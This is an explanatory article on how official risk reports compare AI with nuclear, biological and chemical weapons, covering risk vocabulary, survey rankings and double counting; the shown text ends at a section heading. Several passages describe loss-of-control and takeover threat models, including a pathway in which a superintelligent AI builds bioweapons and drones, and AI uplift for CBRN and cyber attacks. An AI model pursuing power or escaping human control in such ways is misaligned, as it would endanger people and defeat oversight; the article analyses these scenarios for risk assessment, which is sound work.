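# Comparing the risk of AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in official risk reports

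## Official risk reports and the weapons AI is compared with

In official risk reports, governments and international bodies describe the gravest dangers facing a country or the world, and usually score or rank them. Most entries cover familiar dangers such as floods, pandemics, power cuts, terrorism and war. Since 2023, many of these reports have also covered artificial intelligence (AI), and some put it in the same list or table as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Officials use the reports to decide what to prepare for, and people on every side of the argument over AI regulation quote them.

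A nuclear warhead is built to destroy, while AI is a general-purpose technology with many peaceful uses. Physicists can calculate a warhead's effects, but AI's worst effects, if they come, have no precedent to measure.

### The vocabulary of risk

Assessors use the word "risk" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it can mean a danger, a chance or a possible loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Most risk reports score those two quantities as likelihood and impact, though some call impact "severity". A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a pathogen, a warhead or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

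A pan of hot oil on a kitchen stove is a hazard. The likelihood is the chance that it catches fire within a stated period, and the impact is the harm if it does. Suppose a household breaks ten plates a year at £5 each, and has a one in 500 chance each year of an oil fire that would cost £100,000. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an average loss of £50 a year from plates and £200 a year from fires, so the fire is the greater risk, although it will probably never happen. These averages don't show that one fire could ruin the household, whereas it can keep replacing plates indefinitely. A report shows that difference only if it gives likelihood and impact separately.

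A likelihood is also hard to interpret without the period it covers. An event with a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year has a nearly 6 per cent chance of happening over thirty years. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), British assessors look five years ahead for accidents and natural events and two years ahead for malicious acts. A bill before the US Congress in 2022 called for estimates over thirty years.

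In the more detailed definition given in *Disaster risk* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the potential loss depends on the hazard, exposure (who and what is within its reach), vulnerability (how easily they are harmed) and capacity (their means of coping). The same pathogen can therefore be a smaller risk to a country with vaccines and spare hospital beds than to a neighbour without them.

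UNDRR's *Hazard* lists nuclear radiation and chemical spills among technological hazards but excludes armed conflict from the term. The term therefore covers a chlorine leak from a factory but not a chlorine attack in a war. Comparing AI with weapons requires the wider sense of "hazard", which includes deliberate attack.

In 2022 Congress defined two categories of extreme risk in law, and Pielke (2024) reproduces the definitions in *Global Existential Risks*. Existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. Extinction would do that too, so existential risk is the extreme part of global catastrophic risk. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths. According to the US assessment that followed the law, quoted by Pielke,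 there is no accepted threshold for a global health catastrophe from climate change, though at least one earlier report set it at a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people today. The Second World War, which killed some 70 to 85 million people, would fall far short of that threshold.

"Global risk" is a much looser term. The United Nations has no standing definition of it, but its *Global Risk Report* (2024) defines it as an event or condition with a "significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity" and the planet. A debt crisis can fit this definition, and the report includes one in its list of 28 global risks.

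### Who publishes risk reports, and for what

National risk registers serve emergency planning. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a wider internal assessment and is intended for resilience practitioners, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. These readers want to know what they would have to cope with in a bad but plausible event, such as how many staff would be off sick or how long the power would be out. Human extinction is of little use to them as a planning case because there would be no survivors to respond.

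Intelligence agencies write threat assessments to warn political leaders. The best known is the Annual Threat Assessment that the US Director of National Intelligence gives to Congress. It deals largely with adversaries' intentions and capabilities, so a volcanic eruption would not normally fall within its scope, even one that could kill many people.

Legislatures sometimes order risk assessments, and the main American example is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. *Senate Report 117-254* describes the bill's purpose as establishing the full range of risks that could harm, set back or destroy civilisation worldwide, and how likely each one is. The bill as introduced gave this task to the President and called for expert estimates of the cumulative risk, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The Act as passed gave the task to the Secretary of Homeland Security.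 Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, wrote the resulting assessment. A different small team covered each hazard, with Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop on AI and Edward Geist and Alvin Moon on nuclear war.

Congress named six hazards for that study, which Pielke lists as AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics (natural or from synthetic biology) and supervolcanoes. The list leaves out chemical and radiological weapons. This is reasonable in a study of threats to civilisation, but it means the study cannot be used to compare AI with weapons of mass destruction as a whole.

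International bodies publish reports to help states agree on priorities or on facts. The United Nations reviewed more than 40 existing risk reports for its *Global Risk Report*, then ran a perception survey, a questionnaire whose averaged answers produce a ranking. Bengio and colleagues, who had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, summarise research without recommending particular policies.

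The World Economic Forum, a foundation near Geneva that brings together large companies and political leaders, publishes an annual *Global Risks Report* that draws on a perception survey. Journalists and company boards cite the report so often that any account of the subject should include it, but it is not official, because no government commissions it or is responsible for its contents.

### What the weapons category contains

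The Commission for Conventional Armaments defined "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) in 1948. The Security Council had set up the commission the year before, and it needed to establish which weapons were not conventional. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) quotes the definition, which covers "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", and any future weapon with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed.

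The commission had heard a simpler proposal, based only on scale, from Franklin A. Lindsay, a US adviser. Time reported in *Armaments* that he wanted to count any invention that could kill people and wreck property as widely as an earthquake, famine, flood or plague. The commission's definition instead lists the older weapons by name and applies a test of scale only to new ones. A shell of nerve agent is therefore a weapon of mass destruction even if it kills nobody, while a new technology such as AI would have to qualify by its effects. The United Nations used almost the same definition in its 2024 survey, but loosened it slightly to count future weapons that "may have" comparable characteristics, where the 1948 text uses "have".

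Nuclear, chemical and biological attacks have differed widely in how many people they killed. The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 had killed about 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of that year. In March 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people, or 14 counting a victim who died of her injuries in 2020. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, killing five people.

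| Weapon | Deaths from one attack | Who can obtain it | Does the harm spread by itself? | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Tens of thousands or more in a city | Nine states; the obstacle for others is enriched uranium or plutonium | No, though fallout drifts and one strike can provoke others | Two bombings in 1945, and some 2,000 tests |
| Biological | A handful to, in theory, many millions | States; a skilled person with access to a dangerous pathogen | Yes with smallpox or plague, no with anthrax | Sparse, mainly Japanese attacks in China before and during the Second World War |
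| Chemical | A handful to a few thousand | States, and a few groups with money and trained chemists | No | Extensive: the First World War, the Iran–Iraq war, Syria |
| Radiological | Probably few at once; the main damage is contamination | Anyone who gets hold of a strong source from a hospital or factory | No | No known use as a mass weapon |

The biological row covers such a wide span because it includes both contagious and non-contagious agents. Anthrax does not normally pass from one person to another, so an attacker can harm only those whom the spores reach. A contagious agent can keep spreading between people after the attack. UNDRR therefore characterises biological hazards by measures such as infectiousness, incubation period and case fatality rate (the share of patients who die), none of which has a counterpart for a bomb. An assessor can infer almost nothing about the effects of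 a smallpox release from the five deaths in the 2001 anthrax attacks.

Access to these weapons also depends on more than money. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich organisation, made sarin that killed people, but its attempted attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have harmed anyone. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors had charged him. If the FBI was right, one person with the right training and access to stored anthrax carried out the kind of biological attack that Aum could not.

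The 1948 definition included radiological weapons as a possibility. An older United Nations yearbook on disarmament describes them as devices that disperse radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion in order to injure people, and adds that none were known to exist at the time. Officials now often use the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) for weapons, attacks and materials of these four kinds. The term does not imply mass destruction, so it is safer to use for a small attack.

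Some specialists would stop using the older phrase, "weapons of mass destruction". In *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, a writer who worked on arms control at the Pentagon in the early 1990s recalls that staff there tried to discourage its use because they considered nuclear weapons orders of magnitude more destructive than biological or chemical ones. The three attacks support this view, since Hiroshima killed thousands of times as many people as either of the others. The claim is weaker for contagious pathogens. The 1918 influenza was not made as a weapon, but it shows that a disease can kill tens of millions of people once it spreads. A statement that AI is "as dangerous as weapons of mass destruction" could therefore refer to something like the Tokyo attack or to something worse than Hiroshima.

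### Loss of control and uplift

Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They also describe a passive form, in which human control gradually weakens because people rely on AI for so many important decisions, without any system breaking free.

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what they could do using other tools. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to one group with the AI system and another without it, which might have ordinary internet access instead. If 15 out of 100 people succeeded with the system and 10 out of 100 succeeded without it, the uplift would be 5 percentage points. The 15% success rate alone would overstate the system's contribution, because most of those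 15 people would have succeeded without it.

In a loss of control scenario the AI system is itself the hazard, whereas with uplift the harm comes from a weapon and AI makes its use more likely or more deadly. An engineered pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice could appear in a risk report under AI, biological weapons or pandemics, and an assessor who entered it under all three would count the same deaths three times.

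### The steps of a comparison

Official practice already contains some of the discipline that such a comparison needs. The 2022 bill kept likelihood and consequences apart. A description of the British method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published contains another safeguard: officials ask for a "reasonable worst case scenario" for every risk, challenging yet plausible, so that they do not set the best case of one risk against the worst case of another. Put in order, the steps are these:

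1. State what the comparison covers: which event, who or what causes it, where, and over what period.
2. Find out what a ranking measures. A perception survey measures opinion, not frequency or damage.
3. Choose all the scenarios by one rule and score them on one scale.
4. Where a report offers words in place of scores, work out how strong a claim the words make.
5. Estimate likelihood and harm separately, and give the uncertainty in each.
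6. If two reports disagree, check their scope, period and method before concluding that their authors disagree about the world.
7. Choose policy last, and ask of each control whether it would work on AI, since a high rank does not settle that.

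## Stating what is compared, and in what respect

Three texts from 2023 made the comparison of AI with nuclear war famous, but all three leave the event, cause, place and period unspecified. People also tend to overstate their claims when quoting them.

### Three texts from 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories agreed only to that statement, but the headline of the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release Dan Hendrycks, the centre's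 director, called for "the same level of effort" on future AI as the world has put into reducing the risks of nuclear war.

Journalists turned "alongside" into several different comparisons. *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* compared probabilities, saying that AI could create "as high a risk of killing off humankind" as nuclear war and pandemics like COVID-19. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* compared the dangers by size. TechTarget reported that the statement "bluntly equates" them. The Decoder summarised it as a call to take extreme AI risks as seriously as nuclear war, which is the closest to what the signatories agreed to but still slightly too strong.

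On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told journalists in New York that scientists and experts had called AI a danger to humanity's very existence, "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He then gave his own view, according to the United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, that "we must take those warnings seriously". Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, attributed the comparison to Guterres himself. The sentence the scientists signed does not contain the words "on a par", and the closest wording is in the headline of the press release. Massoud's readers therefore got a third-hand version that was stronger than the original sentence.

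The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models, and expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not mention nuclear war, pandemics or human extinction, so it makes no comparison. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) described the Declaration as agreement on "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", although the sentence about catastrophic harm does not specify who would suffer it.

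### Six meanings of "equal risk"

Someone who calls AI as great a risk as nuclear war could be making any of six claims:

- Equal probability: the two events are equally likely within the same period.
- Equal worst case: the worst plausible outcomes are equally bad.
- Equal expected harm: likelihood multiplied by harm, added up over all the possible outcomes, comes to the same figure.
- Equal claim on attention: governments should give both the same money or effort.
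- Similar strategic effect: AI changes how states threaten, deter and bargain with each other, as nuclear weapons did.
- Need for similar institutions: AI needs treaties, inspectors or agencies like those for nuclear technology.

The first four claims are easy to confuse because they often go together. Suppose hazard A has a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years and would kill 10 million people, while hazard B has a 0.01 per cent chance and would kill 1 billion. Each has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths, but A is a hundred times as likely and B would kill a hundred times as many people. They may not deserve equal attention either. If £1 billion would halve the chance of A but cut the chance of B by only a hundredth, spending it on A would prevent 50,000 expected deaths and spending it on B would prevent 1,000. Someone who values the survival of civilisation over and above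 the number of deaths might still choose B.

Comparisons of strategic effect or institutions are about politics, and could hold even for a technology that had never killed anyone. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, discusses strategic effect most fully among the works covered here. Stability between nuclear powers has usually depended on some combination of parity, the ability to retaliate after an attack, clear signals and restraint. The Federation argues that all of these would be harder to sustain if one state had an AI system that radically sped up its weapons development, cyber operations and intelligence work. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but outsiders have no comparable way to see how capable a rival's AI is, so leaders may act on an exaggerated fear of it. AI could therefore destabilise relations between states as nuclear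 weapons have, but without leading to mutual deterrence.

| Claim | Center for AI Safety sentence | Guterres, 12 June 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | No | A possible reading of "on a par", in words he attributes to others | No |
| Equal worst case | No; it mentions extinction only for AI | The most natural reading of the same words | No; "catastrophic", with nothing to compare |
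| Equal expected harm | No | A possible reading of the same words | No |
| Equal claim on attention | In part: a place among the priorities, with no rank | In part: the warnings deserve to be taken seriously | No |
| Similar strategic effect | No | No | No |
| Need for similar institutions | No | Yes, in a separate remark | No; it supports shared research |

To agree with the sentence they signed, the signatories have to believe that AI could cause human extinction, that people can reduce the chance of this, and that doing so belongs among the world's priorities. They could still think nuclear war ten times as likely as extinction from AI, or a tenth as likely. Similarly, a city council can make flood defence a priority alongside road safety without believing that floods kill as many people as cars do.

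The sentence also compares unlike things, since it gives an outcome for AI (extinction) but only types of event for the other two. "Alongside" can't mean equally probable, because extinction can happen only once, while pandemics happen several times a century. Influenza pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 followed.

Guterres made the claim about institutions at the same press conference. The Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) reported that the UN was considering a watchdog for AI along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology. This compares AI with nuclear technology in general, including power stations, and one can accept it without thinking AI is as dangerous as a nuclear war. AFP's *UN chief warns of AI risks to global peace* (2023) reported that a month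 later he told the Security Council that AI could have "very serious consequences for global peace and security". This is a claim about strategy, but he did not say AI's effects would resemble those of nuclear weapons.

### The charge of vagueness

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI in "comparatively vague" terms, and that there are few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. The criticism of vagueness applies to the 2023 statement, which gives no estimate of the risk. A researcher could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction this century at one in a thousand or one in two, and a finance ministry could not use it to set a budget. TechTarget also mentions critics who would rather deal with the bias that AI systems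 already show, and the statement cannot settle that dispute without an estimate.

Defenders can reply that the statement is meant to set an agenda, not to measure risk. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which says that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement is meant to "open up discussion". Hendrycks gave Vincent a similar reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". If the drafters had added a probability, a date or a mechanism, they would have lost signatories who agreed that the subject was important but disagreed about the detail. Diplomats face the same constraint. According to McCarron, in *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*, the UK Government described the Declaration's purpose as establishing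 shared agreement on risks and opportunities and a way forward for international cooperation. Rival states could agree to that, but probably not to a numerical estimate of the risk.

This is a good defence of the sentence, but it doesn't justify the centre's headline, which compares the size of two risks without giving a figure for either. Nor does it make the statement evidence of how large the risk is. The signatures show that many well-informed people, including some who run companies that build AI, took the possibility of extinction seriously in 2023, but not how likely they thought it was.

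### Four things that "AI" can refer to

In these comparisons, "AI" can mean a weapon, an aid for people who make or use existing weapons, a component of nuclear command, or a hazard in its own right, and each meaning requires a different comparison.

AI is a weapon when the system itself carries out the attack, as an autonomous drone or self-directed hacking software might. Chin points out that AI agents could in theory conduct a whole cyber attack without human involvement. The best-known past cyber attacks used ordinary software. The Stuxnet worm reportedly wrecked 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, and the Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya malware caused more than $10 billion in damage. An assessor can compare an AI weapon directly with a nuclear or chemical one by asking how many people one attack would kill and who could obtain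 the means to carry it out.

The Federation of American Scientists uses the term "capability multiplier" for an AI system that helps someone make or use an existing weapon. In biology, it expects AI to make information easier to get, while laboratory skill and access to materials remain serious obstacles. It considers AI unlikely to help terrorists or other non-state groups build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term, though AI might make cruder radiological attacks easier. The useful comparison in these cases is between the same weapon with and without AI. Asking whether AI is "worse than biological weapons" makes little sense when the harm would come from a biological weapon.

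AI in nuclear command means software that helps officers detect an attack or decide how to respond. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disregarded the Oko satellite system's false warning of incoming missiles. The Federation of American Scientists worries that AI could make such an error seem more authoritative and leave people less time to question it. The Federation acknowledges that there are few if any real cases to test this against. The harm would again be nuclear war, and AI would have changed how likely it was. According to The Guardian's *Guterres warns humanity on 'knife's edge' as AI raises nuclear war threat* (2024), Guterres warned in a June 2024 message that the spread of AI multiplies the threat of nuclear war. He was treating AI as one of the causes of nuclear war, after comparing the two in 2023. Both remarks could be right, but an assessor who scored them separately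 might count the same war twice.

AI is a hazard in its own right when people lose control of it. The Federation of American Scientists describes how this could happen quickly, if AI systems automate AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next, or gradually, as reliance on AI weakens human control. It uses computer worms and pandemic viruses, which also copy themselves and spread outside anyone's control, as a guide to the damage a rapid loss of control could do. COVID-19 cost the world economy over $10 trillion. Worms and viruses cannot plan, so an AI system that can might do much more harm. In May 2026 the Federation judged that current systems did not yet appear to have all the capabilities such a scenario would require, and noted that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

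Loss of control is the clearest case in which "AI or nuclear war?" compares two separate dangers, and it is also the most disputed. The Federation divides opinion into three camps. The first thinks the current excitement about AI is largely a mirage. The second sees AI as a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, whose dangers come from the people and institutions that use it. The third expects AI to become an autonomous power, able to act against human wishes. A member of the normal-technology camp can accept every warning about AI and bioweapons and still see no reason to list loss of control separately in a risk register. Two experts can therefore agree about everything AI systems have done so far and still disagree about whether AI is "as dangerous as nuclear weapons".

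### Whether AI could be a weapon of mass destruction

The UN definition of 1948 covers future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the ones it names. The argument for applying it to AI starts with the fact that this test concerns effects, so a technology can qualify even if it has peaceful uses. Chlorine disinfects water, but it is also a chemical weapon when someone fills a shell with it. Similarly, software that steers drones along power lines for inspection could direct thousands of armed drones against a city. Chin includes lethal autonomous weapons among the systems that could cause mass casualties. The threshold may also be fairly low, because a new weapon need only match one of those named, and some chemical attacks have killed only a dozen or so people.

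However, that reading of the threshold would also cover weapons that states generally regard as conventional. Armies have used fuel-air bombs since the 1960s, for example, and a single one can kill more people than the Tokyo sarin attack did. In practice, states expect a new weapon of mass destruction to be far more destructive than conventional weapons, and no AI weapon has yet shown such destructive power.

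An AI system may also not be a weapon at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short companion to its main report, contrasts nuclear weapons with AI, which it calls a general-purpose, "enabling" technology. A language model that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen is more like a textbook or a laboratory, and the definition already covers the pathogen, whoever designed it. The clause fits loss of control even less well, because nobody would be using the system as a weapon.

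A large swarm of autonomous weapons is the best candidate for a weapon of mass destruction under the clause, and could qualify if it were destructive enough. The general-purpose models that most risk reports discuss probably could not. This classification is a poor guide to how dangerous they are, since supervolcanoes and natural pandemics are not weapons of mass destruction either.

### AI as a change to other risks

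*Converging Risks* came out of workshops that more than 300 people attended. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped to convene them and paid for the report, though the Federation of American Scientists states that the views are the authors' own. The report's working model is a formula that American security agencies have long used:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

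Threat covers who might cause harm, with what intent and what capability. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. In terms of likelihood and impact, threat and vulnerability together determine the likelihood, and consequence is the impact. The Federation also treats threat as intent multiplied by capability, so a group that intends to kill but has no capability poses no threat.

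Governments can work on one factor at a time, as they have in arms control. Hotlines between capitals made states less vulnerable to misreading each other, and treaties such as New START limited the size of arsenals and so the possible consequences, though neither removed the threat.

The Federation argues that AI can affect all three factors at once. In a nuclear crisis, it might help an attacker break into military networks, add an opaque component to early-warning systems, and speed up events so that leaders have less time to stop an escalation. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a 20 per cent rise in each would raise the risk by 73 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Nobody has measured the real increases, and the report doesn't estimate them.

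The Federation warns against treating the formula as a law of nature. Multiplying the factors works best when they are independent, and here they often are not. If a government strengthens security at airports, an attacker may choose a railway station instead, so reducing one vulnerability can shift the threat elsewhere. Loss of control causes a deeper problem, because a weakness in the training or supervision of an AI system can turn the system itself into the threat. The Federation compares this with a disloyal employee, who is dangerous because of the access the organisation has granted. A model that treats threat and vulnerability separately has no obvious place for such a case.

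*Converging Risks* says that AI is not currently creating entirely new categories of harm, which supports treating it mainly as something that changes other risks. That claim describes the situation in May 2026. The report adds that more capable systems might generate entirely novel threats, but it deliberately does not focus on them. It also uses its worst cases as stress tests, without saying how likely each one is. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the report as finding that AI is a smaller or larger risk than nuclear weapons.

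### Six pathways to catastrophe

Chin tries to supply the concrete steps that the 2023 statement lacks. He defines a catastrophe as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. He then examines six catastrophes that other writers often connect with AI, and sets out for each a hazard, an event that releases it, and a consequence.

| Catastrophe | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
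|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN attack | A model with CBRN capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | Someone carries out a cyber attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
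| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Energy-intensive data centres | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Environmental damage |
| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable world, made worse by an AI race | Almost any trigger | War |

These rows overlap with the entries in an ordinary risk register, which already lists chemical and biological attacks, cyber attacks, climate change and war. Only the two kinds of loss of control would normally need a new entry, and in the sudden kind, people are killed with biological weapons. In the first row, Chin treats the AI model as the hazard, while a specialist in biological weapons would treat the pathogen as the hazard. Both choices are legitimate, so the same attack can be listed in two places.

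Chin also describes each catastrophe along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends it, whether the AI succeeds or malfunctions, whether humans or AI systems act, whether one agent or many are involved, whether the causal chain is linear, whether outsiders bear the harm, and whether the harm is direct or a side effect. An AI-assisted CBRN attack and a sudden loss of control match on five of the seven. They differ in who acts and whether the harm has to be intentional. Measures such as vetting customers would therefore help against terrorists but not against a system that acts by itself.

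Some of Chin's classifications are doubtful. For example, he treats the harm from a CBRN attack as falling mainly on those directly involved, although the victims of a pandemic would have had no part in the attack. He acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

Chin's historical examples illustrate how things can go wrong, but most are too small to show what a catastrophe would look like. He pairs the CBRN pathway with the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed hundreds of thousands of times fewer people than his definition of a catastrophe requires. For sudden loss of control he uses the Chilean coup of 1973, in which a government quickly lost power to an organised force it could not stop. The pathway comes from a published work of fiction. Chin explains that people who worry about this scenario rarely set out the physical steps, because they argue that a superintelligent system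 would tend to seek power whatever its goals. On that view a detailed story adds little, but a register entry needs an event that someone can score. Chin gives no probability or severity for any of the six pathways.

### One pandemic under three headings

An AI-assisted pandemic belongs under pandemics because of its effects, under biological weapons because of the means of attack, and under AI because AI helped the attacker. How a report handles this overlap can greatly change its total. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic in the next ten years, that it would kill 10 million people, and that the attacker would use AI in 40 per cent of cases. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths. If three teams each include everything that touches their subject, the pandemic and biological weapons teams will each count 100,000 and the AI team 40,000, so the report's total will be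 240,000. The total will be zero if each team assumes that another has covered the risk.

| Heading | Every team enters it | Every team leaves it to another | One team enters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological weapons | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| AI | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 240,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The omission in the middle column could arise unintentionally, for example if the pandemic team covered only natural outbreaks, the weapons team only the arsenals of states, and the AI team only loss of control.

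The 40,000 under AI is also too high a measure of AI's contribution, because some of those attackers would have succeeded with other tools. If the chance of an engineered pandemic would have been 0.7 per cent without AI, AI adds 0.3 percentage points, or 30,000 expected deaths. A report can print that figure beside the entry for biological weapons as the part due to AI, provided it does not add the figure to the total.

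Double counting can also reverse a ranking. If loss of control has an expected toll of 80,000 deaths and nuclear war 100,000 (again, invented figures), AI ranks below nuclear war. Adding the 40,000 deaths from AI-assisted pandemics to the AI entry raises it to 120,000 and moves AI above nuclear war, although the underlying risks are the same.

The same overlap exists in real texts. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks's list of ways AI could endanger society included its use to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. So the "AI" and the "pandemics" in the centre's sentence are not fully separate risks. An AI-assisted outbreak would also fit two of the six hazards in the 2022 US law, AI and severe pandemics.

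The right heading for an outbreak that AI helped cause depends on the report's purpose. Emergency planners are best served by classifying it by its effects, because hospitals need the same beds whoever designed the pathogen. A regulator of AI companies needs cases grouped by cause, to see which deaths better AI safeguards could prevent. A report can include both groupings as long as it labels the one used for the totals.

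To take all this into account, a report could compare the probability that an AI-assisted release of a pathogen kills at least a million people anywhere in the world in the next ten years with the probability that a nuclear attack does. This would compare only probability, and it would not cover loss of control, which needs a separate question.

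## Ranking AI and weapons by survey: the United Nations and the World Economic Forum

The United Nations and the World Economic Forum each surveyed more than a thousand people and ranked AI and weapons of mass destruction in a single list of risks. In the UN survey, the two ranked next to each other, slightly below the middle. In the Forum's survey, their order depends on the question. Neither organisation asked about anything as specific as an AI-assisted release of a pathogen within ten years.

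### How the United Nations built its ranking

The United Nations ran its survey online between February and May 2024. It received 1,786 responses and, after discarding some, mostly because they answered too few questions, kept 1,111. Of these, 83 came from representatives of member states, 436 from risk experts and 387 from civil society organisations. The rest came mainly from companies and the UN's own staff. Some 46 per cent of respondents were from Europe and Northern America, where about a seventh of the world's people live.

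Respondents rated 28 risks for likelihood and severity, each on a scale from 1 to 7. They judged how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from 1 (extremely unlikely) through 4 (neither likely nor unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), and how bad the effects would be if it occurred by then. The online edition of the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2024) defines a risk's "importance" as the product of the two ratings, which can range from 1 to 49.

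| Rank | Risk | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climate change inaction | 37.2 |
| 3 | Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 |
| 5 | Rise in inequalities | 34.7 |
| 10 | Large-scale war | 32.6 |
| 11 | Biorisks | 32.3 |
| 12 | New pandemic | 32.1 |
| 16 | Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 |
| 17 | AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 |
| 28 | Space-based event | 23.4 |

Whether this table shows that the world considers AI as dangerous as weapons of mass destruction depends on what respondents thought they were rating.

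### What the two entries cover

The UN's entry for AI covers the adverse effects, intended or not, of progress in AI and related technologies, and gives growing inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Respondents could also have considered loss of control or help with making weapons, but nothing in the definition suggests either. A respondent who considered only the examples would probably have rated AI high for likelihood, since biased software and AI-generated misinformation already exist, and moderate for severity.

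The UN used its traditional definition of weapons of mass destruction, which lists kinds of weapon without describing an event. One respondent might have imagined a single nuclear explosion, another a nuclear war, and a third the harm of living under the threat of nuclear war. The UN's calculation would have treated all three responses as answers to the same question.

Both entries also overlap with others. The AI entry overlaps with misinformation and inequality, which have their own rows and rank well above it. The UN defines biorisks as outbreaks of disease of natural, accidental or deliberate origin, so a biological attack belongs there as well as under weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear war is also a large-scale war. Respondents rated each risk separately, so a person who feared nuclear war could give high ratings to both war and weapons. Another person might have rated weapons lower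 because they had already counted nuclear war under large-scale war, and readers can't tell from the scores how many people did either.

### Whether a gap of 0.1 means anything

Weapons score 31.1 and AI scores 31.0. Because of rounding alone, the unrounded gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.2.

A different set of respondents would also have produced slightly different averages. The size of this sampling error depends on how widely individual scores varied, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation. The UN's ranking doesn't include standard deviations, so assume one of 10 points for each risk, a plausible figure for scores that can run from 1 to 49. The standard error of each average is then

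10 / √1,111 = 0.30

and the usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, or 0.6 points either way.

The same people rated both risks, so the margin for the gap depends on how closely their two scores were correlated. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the differences between individuals' two scores would also have a standard deviation of 10, and the margin would be 0.6, six times the observed gap. Halving the assumed standard deviation would still leave a margin of 0.3, three times the observed gap. The two risks are therefore tied, and AI could just as well have come 15th or 20th.

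These calculations assume a random sample, but the UN approached particular groups, and their make-up affects the result. AI was among the top ten risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia, while weapons of mass destruction reached the top ten only in the second of those regions. Neither was in the top ten in Europe and Northern America. With more Asian respondents, AI might have finished ahead. The regional rankings are also imprecise, because only 71 people answered from North Africa and Western Asia. With the same assumed standard deviation, the margin there is about 2.3 points.

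### The arithmetic of multiplied ratings

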